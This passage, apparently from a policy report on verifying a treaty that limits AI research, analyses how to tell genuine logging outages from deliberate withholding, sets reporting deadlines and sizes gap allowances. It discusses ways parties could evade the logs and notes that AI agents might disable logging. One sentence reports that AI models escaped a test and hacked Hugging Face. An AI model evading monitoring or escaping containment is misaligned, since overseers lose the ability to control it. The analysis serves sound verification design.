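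The 50% figure is the hardest to defend, because a cheater that uses unlogged machines would probably never go silent. If only 5% of cheaters went silent in a given week, a silent week would raise suspicion from 5% to about 6% if honest outages happened twice a year, and to about 41% if they happened once every five years. So the verifier's conclusion depends heavily on how it expects a cheater to behave, and two governments could reasonably disagree about that.

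It would also be a mistake to repeat the calculation for each week of silence, because two silent weeks often result from one fault, as when DigiCert's logs kept crashing in March 2025. Counting the weeks as independent evidence would repeat the error of treating the Russian stations as unrelated.

The example includes only cheaters and parties with broken equipment, but the Russian case suggests a third group: parties that withhold records to protect something the treaty allows. Suppose 2% of honest parties do this in a given week, perhaps because a laboratory has found a valuable training method. That adds 190 silent parties. With one honest outage in five years, the verifier could be about 92% sure that a silence was deliberate but only about 52% sure that the party was cheating. Proof that someone switched off the log would therefore not prove that forbidden research took place.

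### How often data centers and logs fail honestly

The verifier needs a realistic estimate of how often genuine outages happen. In a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and publishes some of the most widely used outage figures, fewer than half of operators reported an outage in the past three years. If exactly half had one and outages came at random, a typical operator would have one about every four years. At that rate, the suspicion in the example would be about 86% after a silent week, close to the higher of the two original figures.

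According to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), the number of outages per site has also fallen for five years in a row, though the decline has slowed. About one operator in ten described its latest outage as serious or severe.

The outage rate for activity logs is probably higher than this. An operator answering a survey is unlikely to mention a logging service that stopped for ten minutes, but at the invented site a stop that long would mean a missed checkpoint. Logs can also fail while the building around them works normally, as Ayer's count of failures in Certificate Transparency shows.

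A long gap is stronger evidence of deliberate withholding than a short one. The site must publish 52,560 checkpoints a year. If it met Chrome's 99% standard exactly and its failures were scattered, it would miss about 526 of them, or ten a week. One missed checkpoint would therefore be almost no evidence of withholding. A two-day gap would be much stronger evidence, because a well-run site should rarely have one. The verifier should compare each gap with gaps of about the same length caused by real outages, so it needs statistics on how long outages last as well as how many occur.

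The cause of an outage also matters. Power failures are still the most common cause of data center outages, according to TechRepublic's *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*. A power failure that stops the log will often stop the chips too, and if the agents at the site aren't running, the missing records cover no research. A gap is more worrying when the log stops but the chips keep running.

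Shutting down a whole site to fake an outage is also expensive. TechRepublic reports that 57% of operators in the Uptime survey put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. Unplugging only the log server costs almost nothing. Proof that the whole site was down is therefore better evidence of a real outage than a claim that only the log was down, although a government with enough at stake could afford the shutdown.

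### Fishing vessels that switch off their trackers

Five silent stations are too few to test a method for telling outages from withholding, but fishing vessels provide tens of thousands of cases. Many of these vessels carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, so outsiders can follow a vessel until its crew switches the transmitter off.

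Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched for such cases in 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. Signals also disappear when satellite coverage is poor or when many ships transmit at once. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They ignored gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where ships crowd together and signals often drop out as vessels leave the range of receivers on land.
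2. They ignored areas where satellites were likely to pick up no more than ten positions per vessel per day.
3. They ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies a lot over such periods.
4. They classed a remaining gap as deliberate only if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it.

The fourth step picks out vessels whose signals were coming through well until they stopped. Welch and colleagues tested the method on a separate set of gaps for which they knew which were intentional. About 86% of the gaps it classed as deliberate were deliberate, and it misclassified 3.72% of the unintentional gaps. The researchers chose the version that scored best on a measure that weights false positives more heavily than missed cases. Its score of 0.739 implies that it caught only about half of the deliberate gaps.

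The 86% depends on how common deliberate gaps were in the test, and the published figures imply that they made up about a third of the gaps tested. If only 5% of gaps were deliberate, about 40% of the same method's accusations would be correct, because innocent gaps would greatly outnumber deliberate ones. A method that works well on fishing fleets could therefore produce mostly false accusations among treaty parties that seldom withhold anything.

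In the full data, Welch and colleagues found 55,368 suspected cases, which hid up to 4.9 million hours, or 6% of the vessels' activity. Many occurred near the edges of other countries' fishing waters or in places where refrigerated cargo ships wait to collect catches at sea. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its transmitter nine times near Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing there illegally.

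Some fishing crews had lawful reasons to switch off their tracking transmitters. Tuna vessels often did so in areas with many pirate attacks, and American trawlers off Alaska probably did so to keep competitors away from good fishing grounds. The US government could still follow these trawlers through a second tracking system, which the law forbids them to disable and whose signals their competitors cannot receive.

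An AI treaty would benefit from giving laboratories a confidential way to deliver records, such as encrypted copies held by a neutral custodian. Laboratories would then be less likely to withhold records to protect legitimate secrets, so missing records would be stronger evidence of cheating.

A treaty could also borrow the fourth step. The site could send a short test message every few seconds, which would show how well the connection was working before a checkpoint went missing. An overloaded or failing connection often gets worse before it stops, whereas one that someone unplugs usually works normally until then. But a sudden power cut looks like an unplugged cable, and a party that knew the rule could slow its messages for an hour before cutting them off. Welch and colleagues also had known cases to test against, which a new treaty would lack. The parties could create some by staging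 outages during a trial period and recording what each looked like from outside.

### What observers assume about a silent party

A party that knows how others will interpret its silence will consider that before deciding whether to speak. If everyone knows that a seller has evidence about a product's quality and could show it at no cost, buyers should assume the worst when the seller shows nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out this basic result separately.

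The same reasoning applies to activity logs. Suppose one could score each party's week from 0 (no forbidden research) to 100 (the worst possible violation), and that the scores are spread evenly. Suppose also that every party has complete records and can open them for free.

1. If all the parties stay silent, the verifier has to assume the average for each of them, which is 50.
2. Every party with a score below 50 now looks worse than it is, so it opens its records.
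3. The parties that are still silent have scores between 50 and 100, and the verifier raises its assumption to 75.
4. Those between 50 and 75 then open their records too, and the assumption rises to 87.5.
5. This continues until only parties at or very near 100 have nothing to gain from opening their records.

Economists call this process unraveling. In the end, silence protects nobody, and the verifier learns almost everything without having to force anyone.

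In Dye's (1985) model in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, investors know that a company's manager may have no information to disclose. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one who has no information. Similarly, a party that is withholding records can claim an outage and pass for one that really lost them.

The range of scores that parties can hide depends on how often records are truly lost. Suppose scores are evenly spread, as before, and q is the chance that a record is genuinely lost. Parties that have their records then open them if their score is below 100/(1+√q) and hide them if it is above. The verifier should assume that a silent party's score equals this threshold, because it is the average score of all silent parties, including those with real losses.

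| Chance that a party really lost its records | Score the verifier assumes for a silent party | Share of parties with records that hide them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 4% | 83 | 17% |
| 25% | 67 | 33% |

Better equipment reduces hiding, but less than proportionally. Cutting genuine record losses from 4% to 1% only about halves the share of parties that can pass off withheld records as lost. The worst offenders are the ones that hide, so even a small chance of genuine loss is useful to them.

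Checkpoints can reduce that chance further. Once a party has published a checkpoint, it cannot deny that the records behind it existed. It can only claim to have lost them later, which is unconvincing if a custodian holds a copy. Silence about the contents of a published checkpoint is therefore close to the case Grossman and Milgrom describe. A missing checkpoint is closer to Dye's, because nobody outside can be sure what the party recorded during the gap.

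The theory leads the verifier to judge honest parties too harshly. In the row for 4%, a party that has truly lost its records gets an assumed score of 83, although the average for such parties is 50. An honest party therefore has good reason to prepare in advance to prove that an outage was real. If it can, the verifier can remove it from the silent group and will then assume worse of the parties that remain.

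In practice, unraveling may stop early because a compliant laboratory might keep its records closed and accept some suspicion to protect its research. Russia may have made a similar choice in 2019. The theory also assumes that the verifier will act on its suspicions. A government that badly wants to preserve a treaty may accept a doubtful explanation, and the other party may count on that. Whether a court could treat silence as proof is a separate question.

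### Evidence that separates the causes

The most useful evidence is whatever one explanation predicts and the other does not. Timing was important in the Russian case because the simulation gave a separate arrival time for each station. Timing evidence would be easier to misuse at a research site. Suppose a laboratory has 12 notable events a year, such as a model release or the start of a large experiment, and the verifier is suspicious of any outage within three days of one. If these periods don't overlap, they cover 84 days, or 23% of the year, so nearly a quarter of innocent outages would look suspicious. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which events count.

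Evidence from systems that do not depend on the log is harder to explain away. Welch and colleagues describe a fishing vessel that switched off its main transmitter but left one running on its fishing gear. The second signal showed that the vessel met a refrigerated cargo ship during the gap to transfer its catch. The transfer turned out to be authorized. At a research site, power meters and network taps could similarly reveal activity during a gap in the log. They should have their own batteries and their own connections to the verifier, because a fault in a shared power supply or cable can disable both them and the log.

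Power records are especially informative because they show whether the work stopped. In the first version of the Bayesian example, 250 of the 615 silent parties were cheating. Suppose the electricity company confirms a blackout at the minute the log stopped, and that such a blackout accompanies 40% of honest outages but, by coincidence, only 2% of cheaters' gaps. About 146 honest parties and five cheaters fit this evidence, so the chance of cheating falls from 41% to about 3%. Suppose instead that the meter shows the chips running at full load throughout the gap. If this is true of 90% of cheaters and 30% of honest outages, because only the logging software failed in those outages, the chance of cheating rises to about 67%. The percentages are invented, but they show how one independent measurement can greatly raise or lower the estimated chance of cheating.

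A blackout explains missing records only while the power is out. A party could wait for a real blackout, restart its chips when the power returned, and claim that restoring the log would take another two days. The verifier should therefore check the end of an outage as carefully as its beginning. If the meter shows the chips back at full load on Monday evening and the log returns on Wednesday, the party needs a separate explanation for the time in between.

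Network records can narrow down where a failure happened. The party's internet provider can say whether the line was down and whether other customers on it lost service. If the line was working but the site sent no test messages, either something failed inside the site or someone there stopped the messages. If the government controls the provider, records from a second connection through a satellite company based in another country would be more independent.

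Inspectors can also check a claimed outage against repair records. A failed power unit should leave an alarm, a message to the engineer on duty, an order for a replacement part, and a damaged unit that inspectors can examine. A party can forge the documents, but forging them consistently is harder when a foreign supplier holds some of them. Slow repairs are not always suspicious. In 2019, the CTBTO found that long shipping and customs clearance times delayed repairs at its stations. As a remedy, Hamani and colleagues describe storing critical spare parts at the stations and more expensive detectors at regional depots. A treaty could require the same for logging equipment, which would make waiting for a part a much less common excuse.

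The CTBTO also analyzes incident reports from its stations to learn which components cause the most downtime. A treaty organization that did this for every site would gradually replace the invented outage rates in these examples with measured ones. It could also check whether a party's latest explanation matched how similar equipment had failed elsewhere. It would have to count the AI agents as a possible cause, since they might disable or overload the logging system without anyone at the site intending it.

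## Setting publication deadlines

A record is of little use to a verifier if it arrives too late for anyone to act on it. A treaty's deadlines should therefore meet this condition:

```
time to publish + time to analyze + time to respond  ≤  harm time
```

The harm time is how long a violation takes to do serious harm. The time to publish runs from the violation until the verifier can read something that reveals it. The verifier then needs time to notice the problem and rule out innocent explanations, and governments need time to decide on a response and carry it out. If the harm time is 90 days, analysis takes 10 days and a response takes 20, the verifier must be able to read the records within 60 days of the violation.

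### The nuclear precedent

This reasoning comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to ensure that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency's standard agreement calls for "timely detection" but does not define it. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that a group of technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977. The advisers offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

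According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and made all the other parts.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
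| Unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days for metal, 1 to 3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use material, such as natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the same conversion times. The IAEA's timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit, and it may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. An AI treaty could similarly relax its deadlines for a party once there was good evidence that it had no secret data centers.

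Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling, because it is much longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to convert metal. That estimate seems realistic, since Cochran calculates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Detection alone can therefore take longer than the harm time, which leaves no time for a response. A month is also too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapons program. Cochran adds that the IAEA inspects less often than its goals imply, because it has limited resources and member states resist. The nuclear case shows how to reason about deadlines, but the IAEA has not met the timing condition for the most dangerous material.

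### How long forbidden AI research might take

The IAEA can estimate conversion times because engineers know how to make a bomb and roughly how much material it takes. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its threshold. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how many agent-hours would make a research treaty violation dangerous.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives some evidence of how fast large groups of agents can work. It reports that a group of about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow 88 hours after the first agents started. Converting the solution into a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. Solving the problem took at most about 880,000 agent-hours, which is how many the invented site runs in 88 hours.

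The number of agents is a poor guide to how long a result will take. On a related problem, the Euler equations, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents found a solution in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The 10,000 agents at the invented site could do that much work in half an hour, but they might not have found the solution that quickly, because some steps depend on earlier ones.

Mathematics also differs from AI research in that agents can look for a proof mostly by reasoning and running small programs, whereas a new training method usually needs experiments that occupy many chips for days or weeks. The method then does little harm until someone trains a model with it, but that stage can be quick too. OpenAI began training the model behind these agents on August 28, and by September 1 it had improved so sharply that the company decided to try it on the hardest open problems. During the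 attempt, OpenAI switched the agents to a version with further training. The solution came eight days after that training began, not counting any preparatory work.

The most uncertain part is how far a violation could speed up later research. Better AI systems make better research agents, which could improve AI systems faster. Suppose a forbidden project doubles its research speed in the first 60 days. If each further doubling takes the same amount of work, the faster agents finish the second in 30 days and the third in 15, so by day 105 research is running at eight times its original speed. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, each one takes 60 days, and by day 105 the speed has only doubled. A shortage of chips could slow research in both cases. The two cases are the same until day 60, so if a treaty allows a quick response, it matters much less which assumption is right.

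The harm time also depends on whether a rival can catch up. Daley argues that two powers are most likely to accept monitoring if neither is sure that a lead would last. If a short lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to take part. The deadlines would therefore be hardest to meet when a treaty is least likely.

This evidence doesn't support a single figure for the harm time. Drafters could instead test their deadlines against a week, a month, three months and a year. The Navier–Stokes result makes it hard to rule out a week for a single important discovery. The longer periods are more plausible for a new generation of models.

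### Five deadlines

The invented treaty already sets three deadlines: ten minutes for a checkpoint, an hour for including a record and 30 days for access to its contents. A party whose log fails should have two more, one for telling the verifier about the outage and one for explaining it fully. The five deadlines should differ widely because a machine can sign a checkpoint in moments, while engineers may need weeks to find out why a database failed.

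Checkpoints can be due long before the contents of the records because they fix the records without revealing them. Keeping the contents secret still requires a precaution. A checkpoint contains only the root of the tree, but the verifier also sees the hashes of individual records when it checks inclusion proofs, and a hash hides a record only if nobody can guess what the record contains. A rival that knows everything in a launch record except the number of chips, which is between 1 and 10,000, can hash all 10,000 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

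To prevent this, the party adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it opens the record. With a 256-bit number, the rival would have to try about 10^77 numbers for each guess at the record's contents. The party still can't change the record later without changing its hash.

The checkpoint reveals how many records the log holds. If the number of new records jumps from 100,000 to 300,000 in ten minutes, a rival can tell that something large has started. The party could hide this by adding dummy records so that every checkpoint covers the same number of new records. The verifier would recognize the dummies when it opened the log.

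Under the invented treaty, the party has a little over an hour to rewrite the contents before it must publish a checkpoint. If it had to publish the checkpoint only when it opened the contents, it would have 30 days. The contents stay closed for 30 days in both cases. A checkpoint cannot show that an experiment was forbidden, so when a violation appears only in the contents, the time to publish is still 30 days, however often the party publishes checkpoints.

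### Deadlines in other fields

The IAEA's deadline for routine reports can be longer than the one month in which it aims to detect a diversion of the most dangerous nuclear material. Under *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for the IAEA's agreements with states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must report changes in its nuclear inventory within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occurred. A state can therefore report a July 1 change as late as August 30, about twice the one-month goal, so the agency needs inspections to detect a diversion in time.

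A state must also send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of material above an agreed limit. The same applies if containment changes unexpectedly, such as when a barrier breaks, and unauthorized removal becomes possible. A logging outage resembles the second situation because it makes unrecorded research possible. A treaty could therefore require a report of every outage, even without evidence that anyone exploited it. It should also set a deadline, because two governments could argue for weeks about what "without delay" means.

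Laws on AI incidents set reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's shorter deadline may not produce an earlier report than California's. New York's 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a developer discovered a problem and spent two weeks deciding whether it counted as an incident, its New York report could be due on day 17, two days after its California report. California may yet tighten its law,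 SB 53. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Certificate authorities work to a more detailed timetable. The CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), from the shared database that browser makers use to oversee these authorities, were last updated in March 2026. They require:

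- a preliminary report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, stating its impact and whether it is contained or continuing
- a full report within 14 days of the initial disclosure, with a timeline and an analysis of the causes
- a reply to any question within 7 days, even if only to say when a full answer will come

Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* separately requires notice of serious vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

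| Rule | What is due | Deadline | Work at the invented site in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | First notice of a serious vulnerability | 24 hours | 240,000 agent-hours |
| CCADB | Preliminary incident report | 72 hours | 720,000 agent-hours |
| New York, from 2027 | AI incident report | 72 hours | 720,000 agent-hours |
| CCADB | Full incident report | 14 days | 3.4 million agent-hours |
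| California | AI incident report, without imminent danger to life | 15 days | 3.6 million agent-hours |
| IAEA | Report of an inventory change | Up to about 60 days | 14.4 million agent-hours |

In 72 hours, the hypothetical site could do more than four-fifths of the work that went into the Navier–Stokes solution. Deadlines for incident reports give people time to find out what happened, and were not set with thousands of research agents in mind.

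Some certificate authorities miss even these deadlines. NETLOCK's *Failure to file a preliminary incident report within 72 hours* (2026) describes a fault in the service that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid. NETLOCK's monitoring detected the fault on June 16, 2026, and staff fixed it within seven hours. The preliminary report was due on June 19. An outsider raised the problem publicly on June 29, and NETLOCK first reported it on July 3, nearly 14 days late.

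After an earlier late report, NETLOCK had installed an automatic 72-hour countdown with alerts, but it began only when someone entered an incident in the tracking system. The staff treated the June fault as routine maintenance, so nobody entered it. In March 2026 another authority, IdenTrust, missed the later, 14-day deadline, as it acknowledges in *Full Incident Report for bug 2016585 was not published within 14 days* (2026). IdenTrust says it learned of this from an outside reader's comment.

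An AI treaty can avoid NETLOCK's problem because a missed checkpoint is visible from outside. If the 12:20 checkpoint does not arrive, the notice period should start at 12:20, even if no one at the site has decided that there is an incident. Software could send the first notice automatically over a separate connection.

### The case for longer deadlines, and for shorter ones

Laboratories have good reasons to want more time before they open their records. The main one is that a delay lets a laboratory use a new method before rivals can read about it. This argument may weaken as research speeds up, because it is not worth hiding a method for months if others are likely to discover it within weeks.

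A laboratory also needs to check records for passwords, personal data and secrets unrelated to the treaty. Suppose software clears all but one in 10,000 of the invented site's 14.4 million daily records. That leaves 1,440 a day for people to read. At five minutes each, this takes 120 hours, or 15 people working eight-hour days. A longer deadline does not reduce that work, because another 1,440 records arrive the next day. Security review therefore justifies a delay of several days, but a laboratory that wants several weeks has to justify them by the need for secrecy.

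More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. When the IAEA tests a state's accounts statistically, it usually accepts a chance of 5% or less that the test will wrongly indicate missing material. If a verifier of AI research tested whether the logged computing matched the site's electricity use, at the same 5%, a monthly test would give a false alarm about once every 20 months. A daily test would give about 18 a year, and a test at every ten-minute checkpoint would give more than 2,600. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more small violations. It would do better to collect data every ten minutes and test it over longer periods.

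These are arguments against letting people read everything quickly, which the timing condition does not require. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing sensitive data confidentially on small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure. At the invented site, the party could give each record's contents to such a cluster within six hours. The cluster would apply rules that both sides had agreed on and alert the verifier only to suspicious records, which the party would then have to open early. The rest would stay closed for 30 days.

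This is the best way to reconcile the two sides, if engineers can make the hardware secure. But an agent could get a forbidden experiment past the checker by describing it in terms that the checker's rules did not cover. People would still need access after 30 days to find what the checker had missed.

### The arithmetic for the invented site

Suppose access to the contents takes 30 days, the verifier needs 10 days to analyze suspicious records, and governments need 20 days to respond, for a total of 60 days. The table shows how late the contents could arrive under different harm times, and how much a faster verifier and faster governments would help.

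| Harm time | Latest access with 10 days for analysis and 20 for a response | Latest access with 1 day for analysis and 4 for a response |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 335 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 85 days |
| 30 days | Immediate | 25 days |
| 7 days | Impossible | 2 days |

The invented treaty's 30-day deadline leaves time to spare if a violation takes 90 days or more to do serious harm. If serious harm takes only 30 days, the deadline is too long even with the faster verifier and governments. Drafters who choose a 30-day deadline with the slower process are assuming that no violation can do serious harm in less than 60 days.

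With the on-site checker, access takes six hours, analysis a day and the response four days. The total is a little over five days, which fits within a week. If serious harm took only 88 hours, as the Navier–Stokes work did, 58 hours would remain for the response. Two rival governments would be unlikely to negotiate a response in that time, so they would have to agree on it beforehand, for example by giving the verifier the power to stop suspicious jobs at the site.

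The deadline for reporting an outage should be calculated separately, because the verifier notices an outage at the first missed checkpoint but has nothing to analyze. The site should give notice much sooner than the 72 hours that certificate authorities get. Within an hour, it can say when the log stopped, whether the agents are still running and whether staff know the cause. It should be free to correct the notice later. The CCADB requires authorities that misjudge an incident's impact to publish a correction and say what led to the error, and a treaty could adopt the same rule. If the details would help someone attack the log, the site could report to the verifier in confidence. The CCADB lets authorities do this for security-sensitive incidents until they have dealt with the risk.

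Fourteen days is a reasonable deadline for the full explanation. A much shorter one would encourage guesses. Sectigo, for example, had not solved the problem with its Sabre log ten days after learning of it. But if governments waited for the explanation before starting the slower process, they would finish on day 44, too late for a harm time of 30 days. They should be able to start investigating as soon as the log stops publishing.

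| Deadline | Length | Starts from | Work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 10 minutes | The previous checkpoint | 1,670 agent-hours |
| Inclusion of a record | 1 hour | The event | 10,000 agent-hours |
| Access to contents, for the on-site checker | 6 hours | The event | 60,000 agent-hours |
| Access to contents, for people | 30 days | The event | 7.2 million agent-hours |
| Notice of an outage | 1 hour | The first missed checkpoint | 10,000 agent-hours |
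| Full explanation | 14 days | The first missed checkpoint | 3.4 million agent-hours |

The last column would double if the site grew to 20,000 agents. A treaty could allow for this by stating some deadlines as amounts of work. For example, a checkpoint could be due every ten minutes or every 1,670 agent-hours, whichever came first, so the larger site would have to publish one every five minutes. Counting agent-hours would not account for agents becoming more capable, so the parties would also need to revise the numbers as AI improved. INFCIRC/153 leaves operating details to separate documents, called subsidiary arrangements, which the IAEA and a state can change by agreement without amending the main text. An AI treaty could put its deadlines in a similar document, so that the parties could shorten them without ratifying the treaty again.

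## How large a gap to tolerate

Any log will fail sometimes, so a treaty needs a gap allowance, which is how much of the record can be missing in a set period before consequences follow. Drafters might borrow Chrome's requirement that certificate logs be available 99% of the time, measured over a rolling 90 days.

But 1% of 90 days is 21.6 hours, and a percentage alone lets a party use all of them in a single gap. In that time the invented site's 10,000 agents do 216,000 agent-hours of work, about a quarter of the 880,000 in the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run. Over a full year, 1% is 87.6 hours, so a party could hide a run almost as long as the Navier–Stokes one and still report 99%.

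If the treaty counted each 90-day quarter separately, a party could go silent for the last 21.6 hours of one quarter and the first 21.6 hours of the next, a continuous gap of 43.2 hours, without exceeding either quarter's allowance. A rolling window prevents this because some 90-day period always contains the whole gap.

### Four ways to measure a gap

A treaty could limit the total time missing, the longest single gap, the number of gaps, or the computing work left unrecorded. To compare these, suppose the invented site has 4,000 chips, which together do about 2,500 chip-hours of work an hour. Here are four ways for it to miss about 1% of 90 days:

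| What happens | Total missing | Longest gap | Gaps | Chip-hours unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log stops once and the chips keep running | 21.6 hours | 21.6 hours | 1 | 54,000 |
| The site misses 129 scattered checkpoints | 21.5 hours | 10 minutes | 129 | 53,750 |
| A blackout stops both the log and the chips | 21.6 hours | 21.6 hours | 1 | 0 |
| The log stops once, after the site has doubled in size | 21.6 hours | 21.6 hours | 1 | 108,000 |

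The total time is nearly the same in all four cases, even though the blackout hides no research and the last case hides twice as much as the first. The longest gap and the number of gaps identify the scattered failures but do not show whether a site was busy or idle.

The best main measure of a gap is the amount of unrecorded work, because the purpose of a treaty that limits research is to limit what the agents can get done. The verifier would estimate this amount from power meters that do not depend on the log. If the meters failed too, the verifier should assume that every chip ran at full capacity.

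Drafters can also use this measure to base the limit on the harm they fear. Suppose they decided that 100,000 chip-hours of secret research would be dangerous, and that gaps should allow no more than a tenth of that, or 10,000 chip-hours, in 90 days. At the site's normal rate, that is four hours of gaps, equivalent to 99.8% availability. A site twice as large would get two hours.

The figure of 100,000 chip-hours is invented, and governments would struggle to agree on a real one because chip-hours are a crude measure of progress. Eight chips would take more than nine months to use the 54,000 chip-hours in the first case, and the estimate Scher cites suggests that important innovations can need fewer than eight chips.

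The length of any single gap needs its own limit. One 21.6-hour gap is more useful to a cheater than 129 ten-minute gaps, even if the chips do the same amount of work. If an experiment takes ten minutes to load and restart, a ten-minute gap leaves no time to work on it. In 21.6 hours, agents can finish a series of dependent steps before the verifier sees anything. The number of gaps is a poor measure of harm, but it is easy to track, and a rise warns that the equipment or its operator needs attention.

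### How a party can exploit an allowance

The simplest way to abuse an allowance is to use all of it. If a treaty allowed gaps of up to 10,000 chip-hours every 90 days, a party could hide 100,000 chip-hours in about two and a half years without exceeding its allowance. It could save an unfinished project at the end of each gap and resume it in the next. Drafters should therefore treat an allowance as permission for that much secret research.

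A party can also split its gaps to keep each one under a minimum length. If a treaty ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, the site could publish one checkpoint every 11 hours indefinitely. It would miss more than 98% of its checkpoints and never trigger the rule.

Timing is harder to deal with, because each gap may have a good excuse. The best evidence comes from *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021), a study of air pollution monitors in the United States. State and local agencies run these monitors, and federal regulators use the data to judge whether the agencies' own counties meet federal standards. A monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its required data each quarter. Regulators ignore the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was the same as on the other days.

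In September 2013, a monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days, its longest gap in about a decade. The gap overlapped with huge traffic jams nearby, which officials had caused by closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction. Even a gap this long was only 14% of a quarter, well within the usual allowance.

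Mu and colleagues looked at 21 pollution alerts that Jersey City issued between 2007 and 2014, rather than trying to establish why the monitor stopped that month. Officials issue alerts when they expect bad air. The monitor normally collected 88% of its data, but on alert days this fell by 28 percentage points. The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters that behaved similarly in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties violating the standards were 64% more likely to show the pattern than others in the same state.

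EPA officials suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the very peaks it was supposedly preparing them for. No single gap could have settled the argument. It took seven years of alerts to establish the pattern in Jersey City, and a treaty verifier watching one reliable site might wait much longer for enough gaps to compare.

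### Shrinking allowances and notice of maintenance

A treaty could reduce the gap allowance of a party that keeps using it. For example, each party might start with 20 hours a quarter. If a party used more than half its allowance, the next quarter's allowance would be halved. Otherwise, it would return to 20 hours. A party that always used its full allowance would get 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 hours in the first year, a total of 37.5 hours instead of 80.

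But a party could get more hours by alternating between 20 hours in one quarter and 5 in the next, which restores the full allowance. That would give it 50 hours a year. Drafters can prevent this by restoring the allowance only after a full year of low use. Shrinking the allowance doesn't reduce the first 20 hours, so the treaty would still need a limit on the longest gap.

If parties had to give notice of maintenance, perhaps two weeks ahead, they could not explain a sudden gap in their logs afterwards as routine work, but they could still plan forbidden research for the announced date. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to study places where air monitors ran only one day in six, on a fixed schedule. Air quality was significantly worse on the days without monitoring. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped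 to reduce pollution on the days it would be measured.

The verifier could instead choose the maintenance date at short notice, but avoiding the gap is better. A site with two logs can service one while the other runs, so a treaty that required two logs could allow no gaps for planned maintenance and keep the whole allowance for failures.

### Flight recorders and simultaneous gaps

Airlines face a similar problem when a flight data recorder breaks far from a repair shop. *CS-MMEL Issue 2*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives guidance on which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs. If either the flight data recorder or the cockpit voice recorder fails, the aircraft may make up to eight more flights within 72 hours, provided that the other recorder works. *CS-MMEL Issue 4* (2025) left these limits unchanged.

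The rule limits both how much and how long an aircraft can fly with a broken recorder, much as a treaty could limit both the amount of unrecorded work and the longest gap. It also forbids takeoff when neither recorder works, so crash investigators should have at least one record.

A treaty could likewise forbid work at a site whenever its log and its power meters are down at the same time. A party that wanted to hide how much computing it had done would need both to fail. An honest party whose meters had their own power and connections would rarely lose both at once, so the ban would hardly affect its work.

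American rules are more lenient. Under *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a crew may finish its planned flight if a recorder fails after takeoff. Operators that are not commercial carriers may fly for 15 days without a working recorder if they log the date of the failure and post a notice in view of the pilot. They get another 15 days if a qualified person certifies that the repair needs more time. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1991) introduced the 15-day allowance so that a broken recorder would not ground aircraft unnecessarily.

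Regulators can allow this because a flight recorder mainly helps investigators after an accident, and an aircraft flies just as safely without one. The activity log, by contrast, is one of the treaty's main safeguards. Drafters could copy the structure of the aviation rules, but 72 hours would be far too long for a site that does 240,000 agent-hours of work a day.

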